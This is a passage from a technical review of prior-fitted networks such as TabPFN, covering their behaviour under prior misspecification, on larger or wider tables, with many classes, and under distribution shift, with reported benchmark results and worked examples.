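The researchers then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs, and the networks' outputs became much more similar for inputs between 0 and 1. The noise gives every input a nonzero probability density, so an exact posterior exists everywhere. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of label 1 at input $x$ are $100(x - 0.5)$, so the probability of label 1 follows a steep curve through the midpoint. Only about one training input in 32,000 falls between 0.4 and 0.6. This sparse coverage may have been enough because the many examples on either side fix the ends of the curve.

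Müller and colleagues add that a network's architecture can extend what training covers. If the output doesn't change when all inputs shift by the same amount, the network behaves predictably on shifted data that wasn't in its training set. The output of the PFNs in their experiments doesn't depend on row order, so training on one ordering of a table covers every other ordering.

Independently trained PFNs also differ in their predictions. Hülskamp and colleagues trained groups of four with different seeds and separate pretraining data, then measured how often two of them chose different classes on the real tables of TabArena. Beyond about 10,000 pretraining datasets, more data reduced this disagreement only from 9.1% to 7.6% for a small version of TabICLv2, and from 6.7% to 3.7% for nanoTabPFN, a compact reimplementation of TabPFN for teaching. Across all pretraining sizes, the part of the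 error due to limited pretraining data was roughly inversely proportional to the number of datasets. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 to 9 million parameters lowered the disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

They suspect the remaining differences occur on inputs that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the loss. Consistent with this, they report more disagreement on datasets outside the prior's support. On real tables, the disagreement also reflects how the tables differ from the prior, so rare inputs cannot be the only cause.

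Agreement between networks is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because they can all make the same mistake. For any set of networks, the average divergence from the exact posterior equals the divergence of their averaged prediction plus a term that measures how much they differ. When the networks agree, that term is zero, but their averaged prediction can still diverge from the exact posterior by any amount. Müller and colleagues show such a case with the mixture of sine curves and sloped lines. Given data from a sloped sine, their eight best networks all predicted a larger wave than the exact posterior did. The error grew with the slope, and averaging the eight predictions would not have removed it.

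### Departures that help and departures that harm

When the true task is missing from the prior, a network that departs from the exact posterior may predict better or worse than it.

Departing from the exact posterior also helped on the sloped sine. With large contexts, the network's predictions kept the correct shape after the exact posterior had lost it. Müller and colleagues rule out unfamiliar context length as the cause because the network had trained on contexts of up to 100 points.

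The paper doesn't explain why the network kept the better answer. The network may have learned the blended prediction on contexts where the exact posterior also blends, then carried it over to larger contexts where the posterior no longer does. In a separate comparison on the same prior, longer training brought the network closer to the exact posterior, with diminishing returns. If the same happened on the larger contexts, more training would make the prediction worse.

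Networks can also depart from their pretraining prior in linear regression. Hülskamp and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Raventós and others, in which transformers pretrained on a few regression tasks matched the exact posterior for those tasks. Transformers pretrained with task diversity above a threshold instead matched exact inference for the wider family of tasks. This was wrong under the actual pretraining prior, but it helps on any new task from the wider family.

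Müller and colleagues tested a network trained on a prior of functions with a single step. They gave it data along flat lines and moved the lines further apart, which made the data less likely under the prior. The network's predictions stayed close to the exact posterior at first, then turned into nearest-neighbour predictions, which copy the label of the closest context point. This change happened while the data still had positive probability under the prior.

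Copying the nearest label can be more accurate here than exact inference. In the earlier example of a function that steps up to 0.5 and back down, the exact posterior's flat prediction has a mean squared error of 0.031 against the true mean. Copying the nearest label gives about 0.01, the variance of the noise, if we ignore the edges. On a flat function within the prior, exact inference is more accurate, since averaging 100 labels gives an error of about 0.0001 and copying one label still gives 0.01. Nearest-neighbour prediction therefore limits the error when the prior is badly wrong, but it also copies noise that a better method would average out. Müller and colleagues show the change to nearest-neighbour prediction in a single example, so PFNs may not generally behave this way on unlikely data.

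Failing to count identical rows only makes the forecasts worse, because the coin-flip data come from the prior and the exact posterior gives the best available forecast. In the 2024 version of the experiment, with 99 possible biases from 0.01 to 0.99, the exact probability of another head is 0.66 after one head and 0.91 after ten. After ten heads, a forecast still at 0.66 would have an expected log loss on the next toss 0.17 nats higher than the exact forecast's.

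The inability to count does much less harm when the context contains both outcomes. If the network can use only the proportion of heads, it cannot distinguish 6 heads in 10 tosses from 600 in 1,000. The exact forecasts are 0.58 and 0.60, so confusing the two would add less than a thousandth of a nat to its loss. In this setting, the inability to count mainly matters for small, one-sided samples, such as a table of a few patients who all recovered.

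### Early probes of TabPFN

*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) plots the first TabPFN's predictions on tiny artificial tables. Most of the results first appeared in a 2024 blog post, and they come from one set of weights that several later versions have replaced. They are useful mainly as a record of how an early PFN behaved on unusual inputs. McCarter had no exact posterior for comparison, so the plots cannot show whether a strange prediction came from the prior or from approximation error.

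The simplest table had one feature and two rows, a red point at −1 and a green point at +1. The predictions became less certain far from both points and had a small wiggle between them. Ensembling, which averages the predictions from several forward passes with the columns and class labels in different orders, mostly removed the wiggle.

Copying both points up to 64 times had no visible effect, as expected from the counting failure. Copying only the red point raised the probability of red to the left of zero, as it should, but also raised the probability of green to the right. McCarter calls this bizarre and leaves open whether it was optimal for the pretraining data or an artefact of the architecture or training.

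The first TabPFN also failed to detect periodic patterns. In three tables where the classes alternated along the feature, it did not fill in the pattern or continue it, and its predictions moved towards 50% as the number of cycles grew. These predictions avoided confident errors and kept the loss near 0.69 nats per row, but the additional data should have made the pattern easier to identify.

With two features and one example per class, predictions from a single forward pass divided the plane into scattered regions with no sensible pattern. With an ensemble of 32 passes, the predictions resembled nearest-neighbour classification, especially when the points were placed randomly. That method is sensible when each class has only one example, so the problem here was using a single pass, and ensembling mostly fixed it.

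McCarter then tried real data that looked far outside the prior. One dataset had 57 bladder tissue samples, 22,283 gene-expression features and three classes (normal, biopsy and cancer). Over ten random splits, TabPFN clearly beat a support vector classifier and the widely used decision-tree method XGBoost, and it almost matched logistic regression. The ranking was similar when the test samples came from a laboratory batch that was absent from the training data.

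The number of features makes this success look more surprising than it is. The first TabPFN accepted at most 100 columns, so McCarter used its option to select a subset of the features, and the network received small tables shaped like those it was trained on. McCarter also notes that linear models tend to be sufficient for predicting cancer status from gene expression, and a prior that favours simple models suits such a task.

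The other real datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with each pixel value as a column. TabPFN was competitive on the smaller training sets but fell behind as they grew from 30 to 1,000 images. McCarter ranks it last or second-last among the four methods in the summary of these image tests. All four methods used default settings, and tuning might have improved the other three.

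When McCarter repeated the probes on TabPFN v2, it behaved worse than the first version on the small artificial tables. TabPFN v2 adds a fingerprint feature to each row by default, which lets the network distinguish copies of the same row, but the predicted curves became bumpy. On MNIST it improved, moving from last place to the middle at 300 and 1,000 images. The repeat doesn't cover genomics or CIFAR-10 because those tests ran out of memory or took too long. Prior Labs reports that a later version, TabPFN-2.5, did well on sine curves except at high frequencies.

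A new test used the parity function, which labels a row of zeros and ones by whether it contains an odd number of ones. Rows that differ in only one entry always have opposite labels, which makes nearest-neighbour prediction particularly unsuitable. Given 127 of the 1,024 possible ten-column rows as context, TabPFN v2 with ensembling predicted the remaining labels with over 99% accuracy. This may not be generalisation beyond the prior, because the generator for TabPFN v2's training data includes modulo functions, and parity is a sum modulo 2.

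### A test with the wrong simulator

*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler et al., 2025) tested TabPFN v2 on a different kind of misspecification. In simulation-based inference, a scientist has a simulator with unknown parameters and wants to know which parameter values could have produced an observation. The scientist draws parameters from a prior and runs the simulator for each draw. These runs form TabPFN's context, with the simulated outputs as features and a parameter as the label. The real observation is the query row, and TabPFN's predicted distribution estimates the parameter's posterior.

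TabPFN v2 predicts one number at a time. To handle several parameters, Vetter and colleagues sample the first, add it to the features, and predict the next. They compared this method with neural posterior estimation, which trains a new network on the scientist's simulations.

In the misspecification test, the unknown parameters are the two coordinates of a mean. In the true process, the mean comes from a standard normal distribution, and the observations scatter around it with variance 1. To make the prior wrong, the researchers drew the simulated means from a normal distribution with a different centre and spread. To make the likelihood wrong, they changed the scatter and replaced part of the data with draws from a beta distribution. They gave each method 100 simulations and ran every setting with three seeds.

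This test changes the scientist's prior over parameters, which determines what the context contains, but leaves TabPFN's pretraining prior unchanged. It therefore shows how a PFN responds to misleading context rows, but gives little evidence about tasks that its pretraining left out.

The score comes from a classifier two-sample test. The researchers trained a random forest classifier to distinguish samples of the estimated posterior from samples of a reference posterior. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance and so found no difference between the distributions, while 1.0 means it separated the two sets completely.

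Both methods scored worse as the misspecification grew, and a wrong prior worsened the scores more than a wrong likelihood did. TabPFN stayed closer to the reference over a wider range of settings. But the reference was the posterior of the correctly specified model, so the score combines the effect of the wrong simulator with approximation error.

To see how large the first effect can be, suppose there is a single observation and the scientist's prior has the right spread but is off by 2 in both coordinates. Exact inference under this prior gives a posterior with the right width, but its centre is off by 1 in each coordinate. The best possible classifier would distinguish this posterior from the reference with 84% accuracy, so exact inference would score 0.84. A method that failed to follow the wrong prior could get a lower, and therefore better, score.

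TabPFN's advantage therefore has at least two possible explanations. It may estimate posteriors more accurately from 100 simulations, which would fit its strong results in the same paper when the simulator was correct. Or its output may differ from the posterior that the simulations imply and happen to be closer to the truth. Comparing its output with the exact posterior under the wrong prior would distinguish these explanations, and that posterior has a simple formula for normal distributions.

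Vetter and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from ten real neurons, using a simulator that may not describe the neurons exactly. They tested the inferred parameters by running the simulator with them and comparing its output with the recordings. A version of the method that chose its simulations in several rounds matched most of the recordings closely, and it needed about a tenth as many simulations as the corresponding conventional method. This test requires no reference posterior, but it does not check the stated uncertainty around the parameters, which can be wrong even when the parameters reproduce a recording well.

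### Why a generator that is too broad is safer than one that is narrowly wrong

Designers of synthetic data cannot match reality exactly, so they must choose which kind of mismatch to risk. Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) studied this choice before PFNs existed, in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*. They used only images from their own generator to train networks to read Captchas, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots. As with a PFN, their training loss equals the average KL divergence from the exact posterior plus a constant, so it does not constrain predictions on images the generator cannot produce.

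Their network for Wikipedia's Captchas worked well on images from its own generator but was extremely sensitive to small changes:

| Test images | Correctly read |
|---|---|
| From the training generator | 93.6% |
| With faint random noise on each pixel | 24.0% |
| With the letter spacing changed by one pixel | 65.2% |
| Real Wikipedia Captchas | almost none |
| Real Wikipedia Captchas, after training on a broader generator | 81% |

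People can barely see the changes in the second and third rows. For the broader generator, the researchers added random elastic distortions so that the training images varied more than real Captchas do. On Facebook's Captchas, adding the same distortions raised the rate from almost zero to 42%.

Le and colleagues explain the difference with a two-dimensional example. The model assumes that an unknown point comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 2 in each direction, and that the observation adds noise with variance 1. If the true points are also centred on zero but have variance 1, the assumed distribution is too broad. If they are centred on 5 or 8 along one axis, it is in the wrong place.

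The formulas give exact inference an expected squared error of 1.0 with the correct model. A model that is merely too broad adds 0.11, while one with the wrong centre adds 2.9 if the true centre is 5 and 7.2 if it is 8. A network trained on that model's samples adds its own error, because it has seen few or no examples like the real data. Le and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of samples, their network-based estimates of the model's exact posterior also became worse as the true centre moved away from the model's centre.

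They therefore advise making the generator as realistic as possible and, where a mismatch remains, making it too broad rather than too narrow. The link between a narrow generator and the Captcha failures is their conjecture. The elastic distortions may also have made the synthetic images more like real ones, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of greater variety.

Widening the prior also has a drawback, which differs between exact inference and the network. If a family of tasks falls from 1% of the prior to 0.1%, the $\log(1/w)$ bound for exact inference rises by only 2.3 nats for the whole table. For the network, the ceiling $e/d$ rises tenfold unless $e$ falls, and the family receives a tenth of its former share of the training. With a broader prior, the network therefore needs more training, or better generalisation between tasks, to predict equally well on each family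 the prior covers.

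## Datasets with more rows, columns or classes than in pretraining

A PFN can fail because a table is larger than any in its pretraining, even if its prior is a good fit for the process that generated the data. However, the first TabPFN, which was pretrained on contexts of up to 1,023 rows, kept improving on longer ones. Nagler's theory explains both this improvement and its limit.

### Why more rows reduce variance but not necessarily bias

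The theory treats the pretrained network as a fixed function that computes label probabilities from a context and a query row, and it does not rely on Bayes' theorem. The network's weights act as tuning parameters, which pretraining sets to values that work well on average for the tasks and table sizes it covers.

Nagler's simplest example is the window smoother, which estimates the probability of each label as its share among the context rows within a fixed distance of the query. That distance is the only tuning parameter. Suppose pretraining on small tables has set it, and a user then supplies 100,000 rows instead of 1,000. The window holds about 100 times as many rows, so the random error of the average becomes much smaller. But the window is still as wide, so if the label probability curves inside it, the average still differs from the probability at the query. A statistician would shrink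 the window's width in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of rows and $d$ the number of features. With five features, the window would be about 40% narrower at 100,000 rows than at 1,000.

The same split applies to any fixed predictor. Write $q(y \mid x, D_n)$ for its output on a context of $n$ rows and $p_0(y \mid x)$ for the true probability. Then

$$q(y \mid x, D_n) - p_0(y \mid x) = \underbrace{q(y \mid x, D_n) - \mathbb{E}[q(y \mid x, D_n)]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(y \mid x, D_n)] - p_0(y \mid x)}_{\text{bias}}$$

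where the expectation averages over all contexts of $n$ rows that the true process could generate.

The variance term depends on how much one row can change the output. If replacing a row changes the output by at most $L/n^{\alpha}$ for some constant $L$, the output stays within roughly $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ of its mean with high probability. Nagler shows that attention, the averaging operation inside a transformer, satisfies this condition with $\alpha = 1$. An attention layer scores each context row by its similarity to the query, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to give weights that add up to one. Nagler's proof assumes bounded features and network weights, which keep the scores between −4 and 4, so no row's weight can exceed $e^8/n$, or about $3{,}000/n$, which is 0.3% in a context of a million rows. The output therefore varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$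 and its variance falls as $1/n$, whatever the network learned in pretraining.

The bias has no such guarantee. Nagler proves that a predictor whose bias vanishes for a rich class of tasks must be local, meaning that in the limit only context rows very close to the query affect its output. Two tasks in such a class can have the same label probabilities near the query and different ones elsewhere. An unbiased predictor must give the same answer at the query for both, so the labels of distant rows cannot matter. The argument fails for a narrow class such as straight lines, where two tasks that agree near the query agree everywhere and distant rows are useful evidence.

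Softmax attention cannot become local in this sense, because an exponential is never zero. Suppose 1% of the rows are close to the query, and each has a score 5 higher than the distant rows. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the close rows together receive 60% of the weight and the distant rows 40%. These shares are the same for 10,000 rows and for 10 million. More generally, by Nagler's limit theorem, each attention average converges to an average over the whole data distribution as the context grows, with similar rows counted more heavily.

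A network can still have a small bias if its later layers combine several such averages well. Pretraining encourages this, but only at the dataset sizes it includes. Nagler sees no reason to expect the bias to fall further on larger datasets. His proof covers a network with one attention layer, but he expects the result to hold for deeper ones.

### Nagler's simulation and the nearest-neighbour remedy

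Nagler tested the prediction on the first TabPFN, using 500 simulated datasets with five independent, normally distributed features. The probability of label 1 was $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(x_1 + \dots + x_5)$. The sum of the features has a standard deviation of 2.24, so the sine completes about 1.4 cycles over the central 95% of the rows. He measured squared bias and variance at 100 query rows. The variance fell as $1/n$ throughout, where $n$ is the number of training rows, but the bias stopped falling at about 1,000 training rows and stayed above zero.

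The levelling off at the largest pretraining size fits the theory, but the simulation does not rule out the prior as a cause. McCarter found that the same network could not continue periodic patterns even in tiny tables, so it may have predicted a sine function poorly at any size.

Nagler's remedy works with any pretrained network. For each query row, the user keeps only the $k$ nearest context rows and discards the rest. Within a small neighbourhood the label probability is nearly flat, and flat functions are easier for the network to approximate. He sets

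$$k = \min\left(500, \left\lceil n^{4/(d+4)} \right\rceil\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The exponent is the one at which the number of rows in the statistician's shrinking window grows. With 10,000 rows and five features, $10{,}000^{4/9}$ is 59.9, so the network receives 60 rows and never sees the other 9,940. In the simulated task, the 60 rows nearest to a query at the centre have feature sums with a standard deviation of about 0.56, a quarter of the spread in the full table. Over so short a stretch, the sine is almost a straight line.

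With this change, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 rows, at the cost of a slightly larger variance. Nagler tested it only with five features, and the formula becomes impractical with many more:

| Context rows | Rows kept, 5 features | Rows kept, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 167 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | 10 |

In 20 dimensions even the nearest rows tend to be far away, and a handful of labels gives a poor estimate of a probability. Retrieval is also slow because every query row needs its own context. Later systems nevertheless adopted the idea with other choices of $k$. *Retrieval & Fine-Tuning for In-Context Tabular Models* (2024) combines retrieving context rows with further training on the user's table. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* lists a model that retrieves neighbours for every query and therefore has no upper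 limit on the number of labelled rows.

In *Chunked TabPFN*, Sergazinov and Yin (2025) object to selecting or compressing the context because a PFN is meant to approximate the posterior given all the data. Their objection would be decisive for exact inference with a correct prior, where discarding rows never improves predictions on average. It is weaker for a network outside its pretraining range, where nobody has shown that the output still approximates a posterior. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether such a network does better with all the rows or with a selection of them.

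### Results with up to a million rows

Sergazinov and Yin made it practical to give TabPFN v2 the whole table. Standard attention code can run out of memory because it stores a score for every pair of rows. Their version processes the rows in blocks and keeps only running totals, from which it computes the same softmax average up to rounding. They did not change the network's weights, so the experiment shows how the original model behaves on longer contexts.

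They used 15 tables from TabArena with more than 15,000 rows each and drew random subsets of increasing size as context. For classification they report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On average it rose steadily up to 100,000 rows. In regression, the error fell until about 20,000 rows. Seven of the tables improved continuously, seven reached a plateau, and one, a credit-scoring table, got slightly worse with more context. (Their conference slides, *ChunkedTabPFN* (2026), say that performance "never degrades", which overlooks the credit table.)

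Sergazinov and Yin say TabPFN v2 was pretrained on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, but Hollmann and colleagues give that figure as the upper limit of their main tests. The model may therefore start extrapolating at fewer than 10,000 rows.

Both common patterns are compatible with Nagler's theory. Performance plateaus when little variance is left and the bias stays constant. Continued improvement can come from variance that is still shrinking or from falling bias, which the theory gives no reason to expect at these sizes. If variance falls as $1/n$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 rows removes only a tenth as much of it as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so large late gains would suggest falling bias. Sergazinov and Yin did not measure the two separately. The AUC also does not detect some kinds of bias, because it depends only on the order of the predictions and stays the same if a network pulls every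 probability halfway towards 50%.

Compared with other methods on the same 15 tables, TabPFN v2 did well in regression and less well in classification. The strongest conventional competitor was CatBoost, a gradient-boosting method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones.

| Method | Average AUC (higher is better) | Average normalised regression error (lower is better) | Average fitting time |
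|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2, full context | 0.826 | 0.534 | 12 seconds |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.845 | 0.538 | 9.6 hours |
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.845 | 0.543 | 4.4 minutes |
| Linear model, default settings | 0.819 | 0.901 | 8 seconds |

The classification result is weaker than the description "competitive accuracy" suggests. TabPFN v2 gained only 0.007 over a linear model, while CatBoost gained 0.026.

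TabPFN-3, which Prior Labs built for much larger tables, rescales its attention according to the number of rows, a technique it takes from TabICLv2. This change bears directly on Nagler's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the rescaling multiplied every score by the logarithm of $n$, the number of rows. An initial score gap of 0.5 between close and distant rows would then become a weight ratio of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 at 10,000 rows and 1,000 at a million. If 1% of the rows are close, their share of the weight would grow from 50% to 91%. Attention of this kind can therefore become local as the table grows. Nagler suggested this general type of scaling in 2023 and noted that it increases sensitivity to individual rows.

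Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on 13 tables with 100,000 to a million context rows and at most 200 columns. In a single forward pass, TabPFN-3 scored better on average than boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on both the nine classification tables and the four regression tables. The company also drew subsets of 100,000, 250,000, 500,000 and a million rows from the four tables with at least a million rows, and TabPFN-3 led at every size. It also ranked first on 14 tables of more than 100,000 rows from TALENT, a public benchmark.

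The company chose the 13 tables itself and reports scores relative to competing methods. A lead that persists from 100,000 to a million rows therefore shows that TabPFN-3 keeps pace with the tree-based methods, but not that its bias is falling towards zero.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, an independent 2026 paper that covers eight clinical datasets, reports results less favourable to TabPFN-3 than the company's benchmark. TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on small datasets such as diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but these leads are within the reported spread. XGBoost led by more than the spread on two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). Intensive-care records differ from the smaller datasets in more than size, so these results don't identify the cause, but they are a reason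 not to treat the company's benchmark as settled.

### Where the gap to boosted trees comes from

There are three possible explanations when a PFN does worse than boosted trees on a table with many rows. The user may have discarded rows to fit the network's limits, the fixed predictor may have a bias that more rows don't remove, or the prior may give too little weight to that kind of task.

Discarding rows does cost accuracy. Ye, Liu and Chao (2025), in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, compared methods on 18 tables in which rows times columns exceeded a million, all with default settings. TabPFN v2 had an average rank of 3.97 among five representative methods, against 1.89 for CatBoost, and only a linear model did worse. They then tried several ways to make better use of the labelled rows:

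- Draw 10,000 rows at random, predict, repeat four times and combine the predictions.
- Choose 10,000 representative rows by clustering.
- Use 10,000 rows as context, pass the remaining labelled rows through the network as if they were queries, and fit a logistic regression to the network's internal representation of them.
- Split the table with a shallow decision tree and run TabPFN separately in each part.

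All four improved on plain TabPFN v2. The last two, which make use of every labelled row, improved it most.

The decision tree probably also helps because it is a form of Nagler's localisation that measures closeness only on features that matter for the label, which avoids the trouble with distances in 20 dimensions. Ye and colleagues limit the tree to ten levels for tables above 100,000 rows. That allows up to 1,024 parts, so a table with a million rows would have about 1,000 in each, a size well covered in pretraining.

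Neither discarded rows nor tuning can explain the classification gap in Sergazinov and Yin's experiment, because the network received the whole table and CatBoost reached the same AUC with default settings. The remaining explanation is bias in the broad sense, an error that persists when the context is large. The available experiments do not show whether this bias comes from the fixed predictor or the prior. Localisation would not distinguish the two, because it helps in both cases. The function is flatter over a smaller neighbourhood, and a flat function is easy to predict under almost any prior.

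Retraining the same network with the same prior on longer tables would show more clearly whether table size causes the gap with tree-based models. If the gap remained, the cause would be the prior or the architecture. TabPFN-3 doesn't isolate the effect of table size, because Prior Labs also changed the architecture and the prior, and increased the classification model from 7 million parameters in TabPFN v2 to 53 million. Its results still make it unlikely that PFNs in general must fall behind tree-based models on long tables.

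### Why many columns are hard

Wide tables were a clearer weakness of TabPFN v2. On 261 small and medium tables, Ye and colleagues found it the most accurate method more often than any of its 26 competitors, on 25% of the tables. They then tested it on 18 classification tables with 2,000 to 22,283 columns, 14 of which had at most 210 rows. The average ranks among five methods were:

| Method | Average rank (lower is better) |
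|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network trained on each table | 2.14 |
| Logistic regression | 2.27 |
| CatBoost | 2.82 |
| TabPFN v2 | 3.36 |
| ModernNCA, a neural network that compares neighbours | 4.41 |

The model loses to logistic regression on tables with so many columns, even though it beat far more elaborate methods on ordinary tables. Ye and colleagues suggest that this happens because pretraining included no tables this large and because attention over that many columns takes a lot of computation.

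Part of the difficulty would remain even with exact inference. Suppose five columns determine the label, and the prior considers every set of five equally likely. With 100 columns there are 75 million such sets, and with 20,000 columns there are about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$. By the $\log(1/w)$ bound, not knowing the right set can add up to 18 nats of log loss with 100 columns and 45 nats with 20,000. Forecasting 50% for each of 100 patients gives a total log loss of 69 nats, so with 20,000 columns the added loss can cancel about two thirds of the largest possible improvement over that forecast. Chance correlations also get stronger as columns are added. With 100 rows, the strongest correlation between the label and an irrelevant column is typically about 0.27 among 100 columns and 0.4 among 20,000.

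A good prior for wide tables therefore has to make some kinds of structure more likely than others, for instance that few columns matter or that many carry the same signal. A prior whose tables have at most a few hundred columns doesn't do this for tables with 20,000.

TabPFN v2 alternates between attention across rows and attention across columns. Softmax dilutes the weight on relevant columns as more columns are added, just as it does with rows. If five relevant columns have attention scores 5 higher than the others, they receive 89% of the weight in a table of 100 columns but only 3.6% in a table of 20,000. The rest goes to the other columns, which add a lot of noise to the signal.

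TabPFN v2 also has to distinguish columns without any information about what they mean. According to Ye and colleagues, it adds a random vector to each column's representation, which works because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. When a dataset has thousands of columns and the vectors have far fewer dimensions, some vectors will be quite similar by chance, so the network may not fully distinguish those columns. Ye and colleagues did not test this, and its practical effect may be small.

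### Splitting wide tables into narrower ones

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose drawing four random subsets of the columns, running TabPFN v2 on each and taking a majority vote. This moved TabPFN v2 from well behind to second place in average accuracy among the methods they compared. Compressing the columns with principal component analysis, which replaces them with a few weighted sums that capture most of their variation, also helped, but less consistently. McCarter's good result on gene-expression data with an earlier TabPFN also relied on reducing the number of columns, in that case by selecting a subset of the features.

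Subsets of columns work well when many columns carry overlapping information, as genes often do, because almost any subset then contains enough of the signal, but they work badly when the label depends on a specific combination of columns. If each run uses 200 of 20,000 columns, the chance that it includes two particular columns is about one in 10,000.

TabPFN-3 has this strategy built in. By default, each of its estimators (forward passes whose predictions the software averages) takes at most 200 columns, and the software rotates through the columns so that, with enough estimators, each column is used at least once. Covering a table with 22,215 columns takes 112 estimators, and 32 estimators cover at most 6,400 of those columns, or 29%. Above 100,000 rows, the software instead selects columns by importance, as ranked by a small tree model.

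Prior Labs tested TabPFN models on six classification tables, mostly biomedical, with 102 to 322 rows and 1,117 to 22,215 columns. TabPFN-3 with 32 estimators scored best, but when both models used the same number of estimators, a version of TabPFN-2.5 with extra training on real tables could do slightly better. The company suggests that the older model benefits from taking 500 columns per estimator and from its attention across columns. TabPFN-3 replaced that attention with an early step that compresses each row into one fixed-length vector, which the company acknowledges can become a bottleneck when a table is both long and wide.

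These results are clearly better than those Ye and colleagues found for TabPFN v2, but the two tests are hard to compare. The main competitors in Prior Labs' internal tests are boosted trees and TabICLv2. Trees easily overfit to chance patterns on wide tables, and logistic regression ranked above CatBoost in the test by Ye and colleagues. A lead over trees is therefore weaker evidence of good performance on wide tables than on long ones.

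Engineers who use TabPFN on wide problems still reduce the data themselves. *HOLMES* (Xing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often memory circuits fail because of random manufacturing variation, with 108 to 1,152 varying quantities as columns. When the number of columns exceeds TabPFN's limit, it keeps those with the most information about failure. It also caps the number of context rows and fills up to half of them with failures, which are extremely rare in reality. Its estimates of the failure rate stayed within 5.9% of the reference in all five test circuits, while the strongest competing method that used every column was off by up to 25.8%.

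Failures are far more common in such a context than in reality, so TabPFN's failure probabilities are much too high to take literally. Xing and colleagues use them only to rank candidate circuits, then correct the final estimate with weights computed from the known distribution of the manufacturing variation. Their success shows that a PFN can be useful well outside its size limits as part of a method that doesn't need accurate probabilities from it.

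### More classes than outputs

Extra classes cause a more abrupt failure because TabPFN versions up to 2.6 have a fixed number of outputs (ten in TabPFN v2).

Ye and colleagues handle more than ten classes by writing each class number in decimal digits and predicting each digit separately. With 15 classes, one run of TabPFN v2 predicts the tens digit and another predicts the ones digit, so neither run needs more than ten outputs. A table with $C$ classes needs $\lceil \log_{10} C \rceil$ digits. On 12 tables with more than ten classes, this method had the second-best average accuracy.

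Predicting the digits separately can produce a class that the row cannot belong to. Suppose a row belongs to class 03 or class 14 with equal probability. The tens digit is then 0 or 1 and the ones digit 3 or 4, each with probability one half, so the combined answer is as likely to be 04 or 13 as 03 or 14. Ye and colleagues reduce this problem by renumbering the classes at random about $\sqrt{C}$ times and combining the results. This helps because the spurious candidates change with each numbering, so only the real ones recur every time.

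Splitting the class labels into digits gives the model tables it can process, but it also creates unnatural tasks. "All classes that end in 3" is a collection of unrelated groups, and a prior that favours simple rules gives little weight to the complicated boundary around it.

TabPFN-3 no longer has a fixed output for each class. Its last step compares the query row with every context row, turns the similarities into attention weights $a_i$ that add up to one, and lets the context rows vote with their labels:

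$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if row $i$ has label $y$ and 0 otherwise. (The network averages several such votes.) The formula works for any number of classes. The limit of 160 comes from an earlier step, in which the network represents each label by a vector that it learned in pretraining, and it has only 160 of them. Prior Labs also added tasks with many classes to the prior, so the larger number is no longer an unseen shape.

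The company tested the change on nine regression tables from TabArena. It divided each table's numerical label into up to 100 intervals and numbered the intervals in random order. TabPFN-3 reached a normalised AUC of 1.00, against 0.89 for TabICLv2 and 0.83 for TabPFN-2.5, both of which needed workarounds. Boosted trees did notably worse, even after an hour of tuning. These normalised scores are relative, so 1.00 does not mean perfect classification.

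This benchmark suits a PFN unusually well. The first TabPFN's generator made its classes in almost the same way, and if TabPFN-3's generator still works similarly, the test tables closely resemble its pretraining data. Other kinds of classes, such as plant species or product categories, need not lie along a single hidden scale. Prior Labs also reports strong results on the four TALENT tables with more than 50 classes. It did not construct those tables, but four are too few to establish how the network handles many classes in general.

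## When the rows to be predicted differ from the rows given as context

A PFN can predict badly when the query rows follow a different distribution from the context rows, even if the table has a familiar size and comes from a process inside the prior. Three standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which part of the process stays fixed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes, but the probability of each label given the features does not. Suppose age is the only feature:

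| Age | Share of context | Share of query | Rate of diagnosis in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 70% | 40% |

The overall diagnosis rate rises from 16% in the context rows to 31% in the query rows, although a patient of a given age has the same risk in both.

In label shift, the label proportions change, but the features of each class keep their distribution. *TAFFY* (2026) expresses the change as a weight for each class. The new probability of a label given the features is proportional to the old probability times the weight of that label. In this example the label is whether the patient is ill, and the only feature is a test result:

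| | Context | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 10% |
| Ill patients who test positive | 90% | 90% |
| Healthy patients who test positive | 10% | 10% |
| Positive patients who are ill | 90% | 50% |

The test works equally well in both groups, but a positive result means much less where the illness is rare.

Concept shift is a change in the rule that links features to labels. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, define it as a change in the label probabilities given the features while the features keep their distribution. It could happen if the query hospital diagnoses the same disease at a lower threshold:

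| Blood reading | Share of patients in both | Diagnosed in context | Diagnosed in query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| High | 20% | 90% | 90% |

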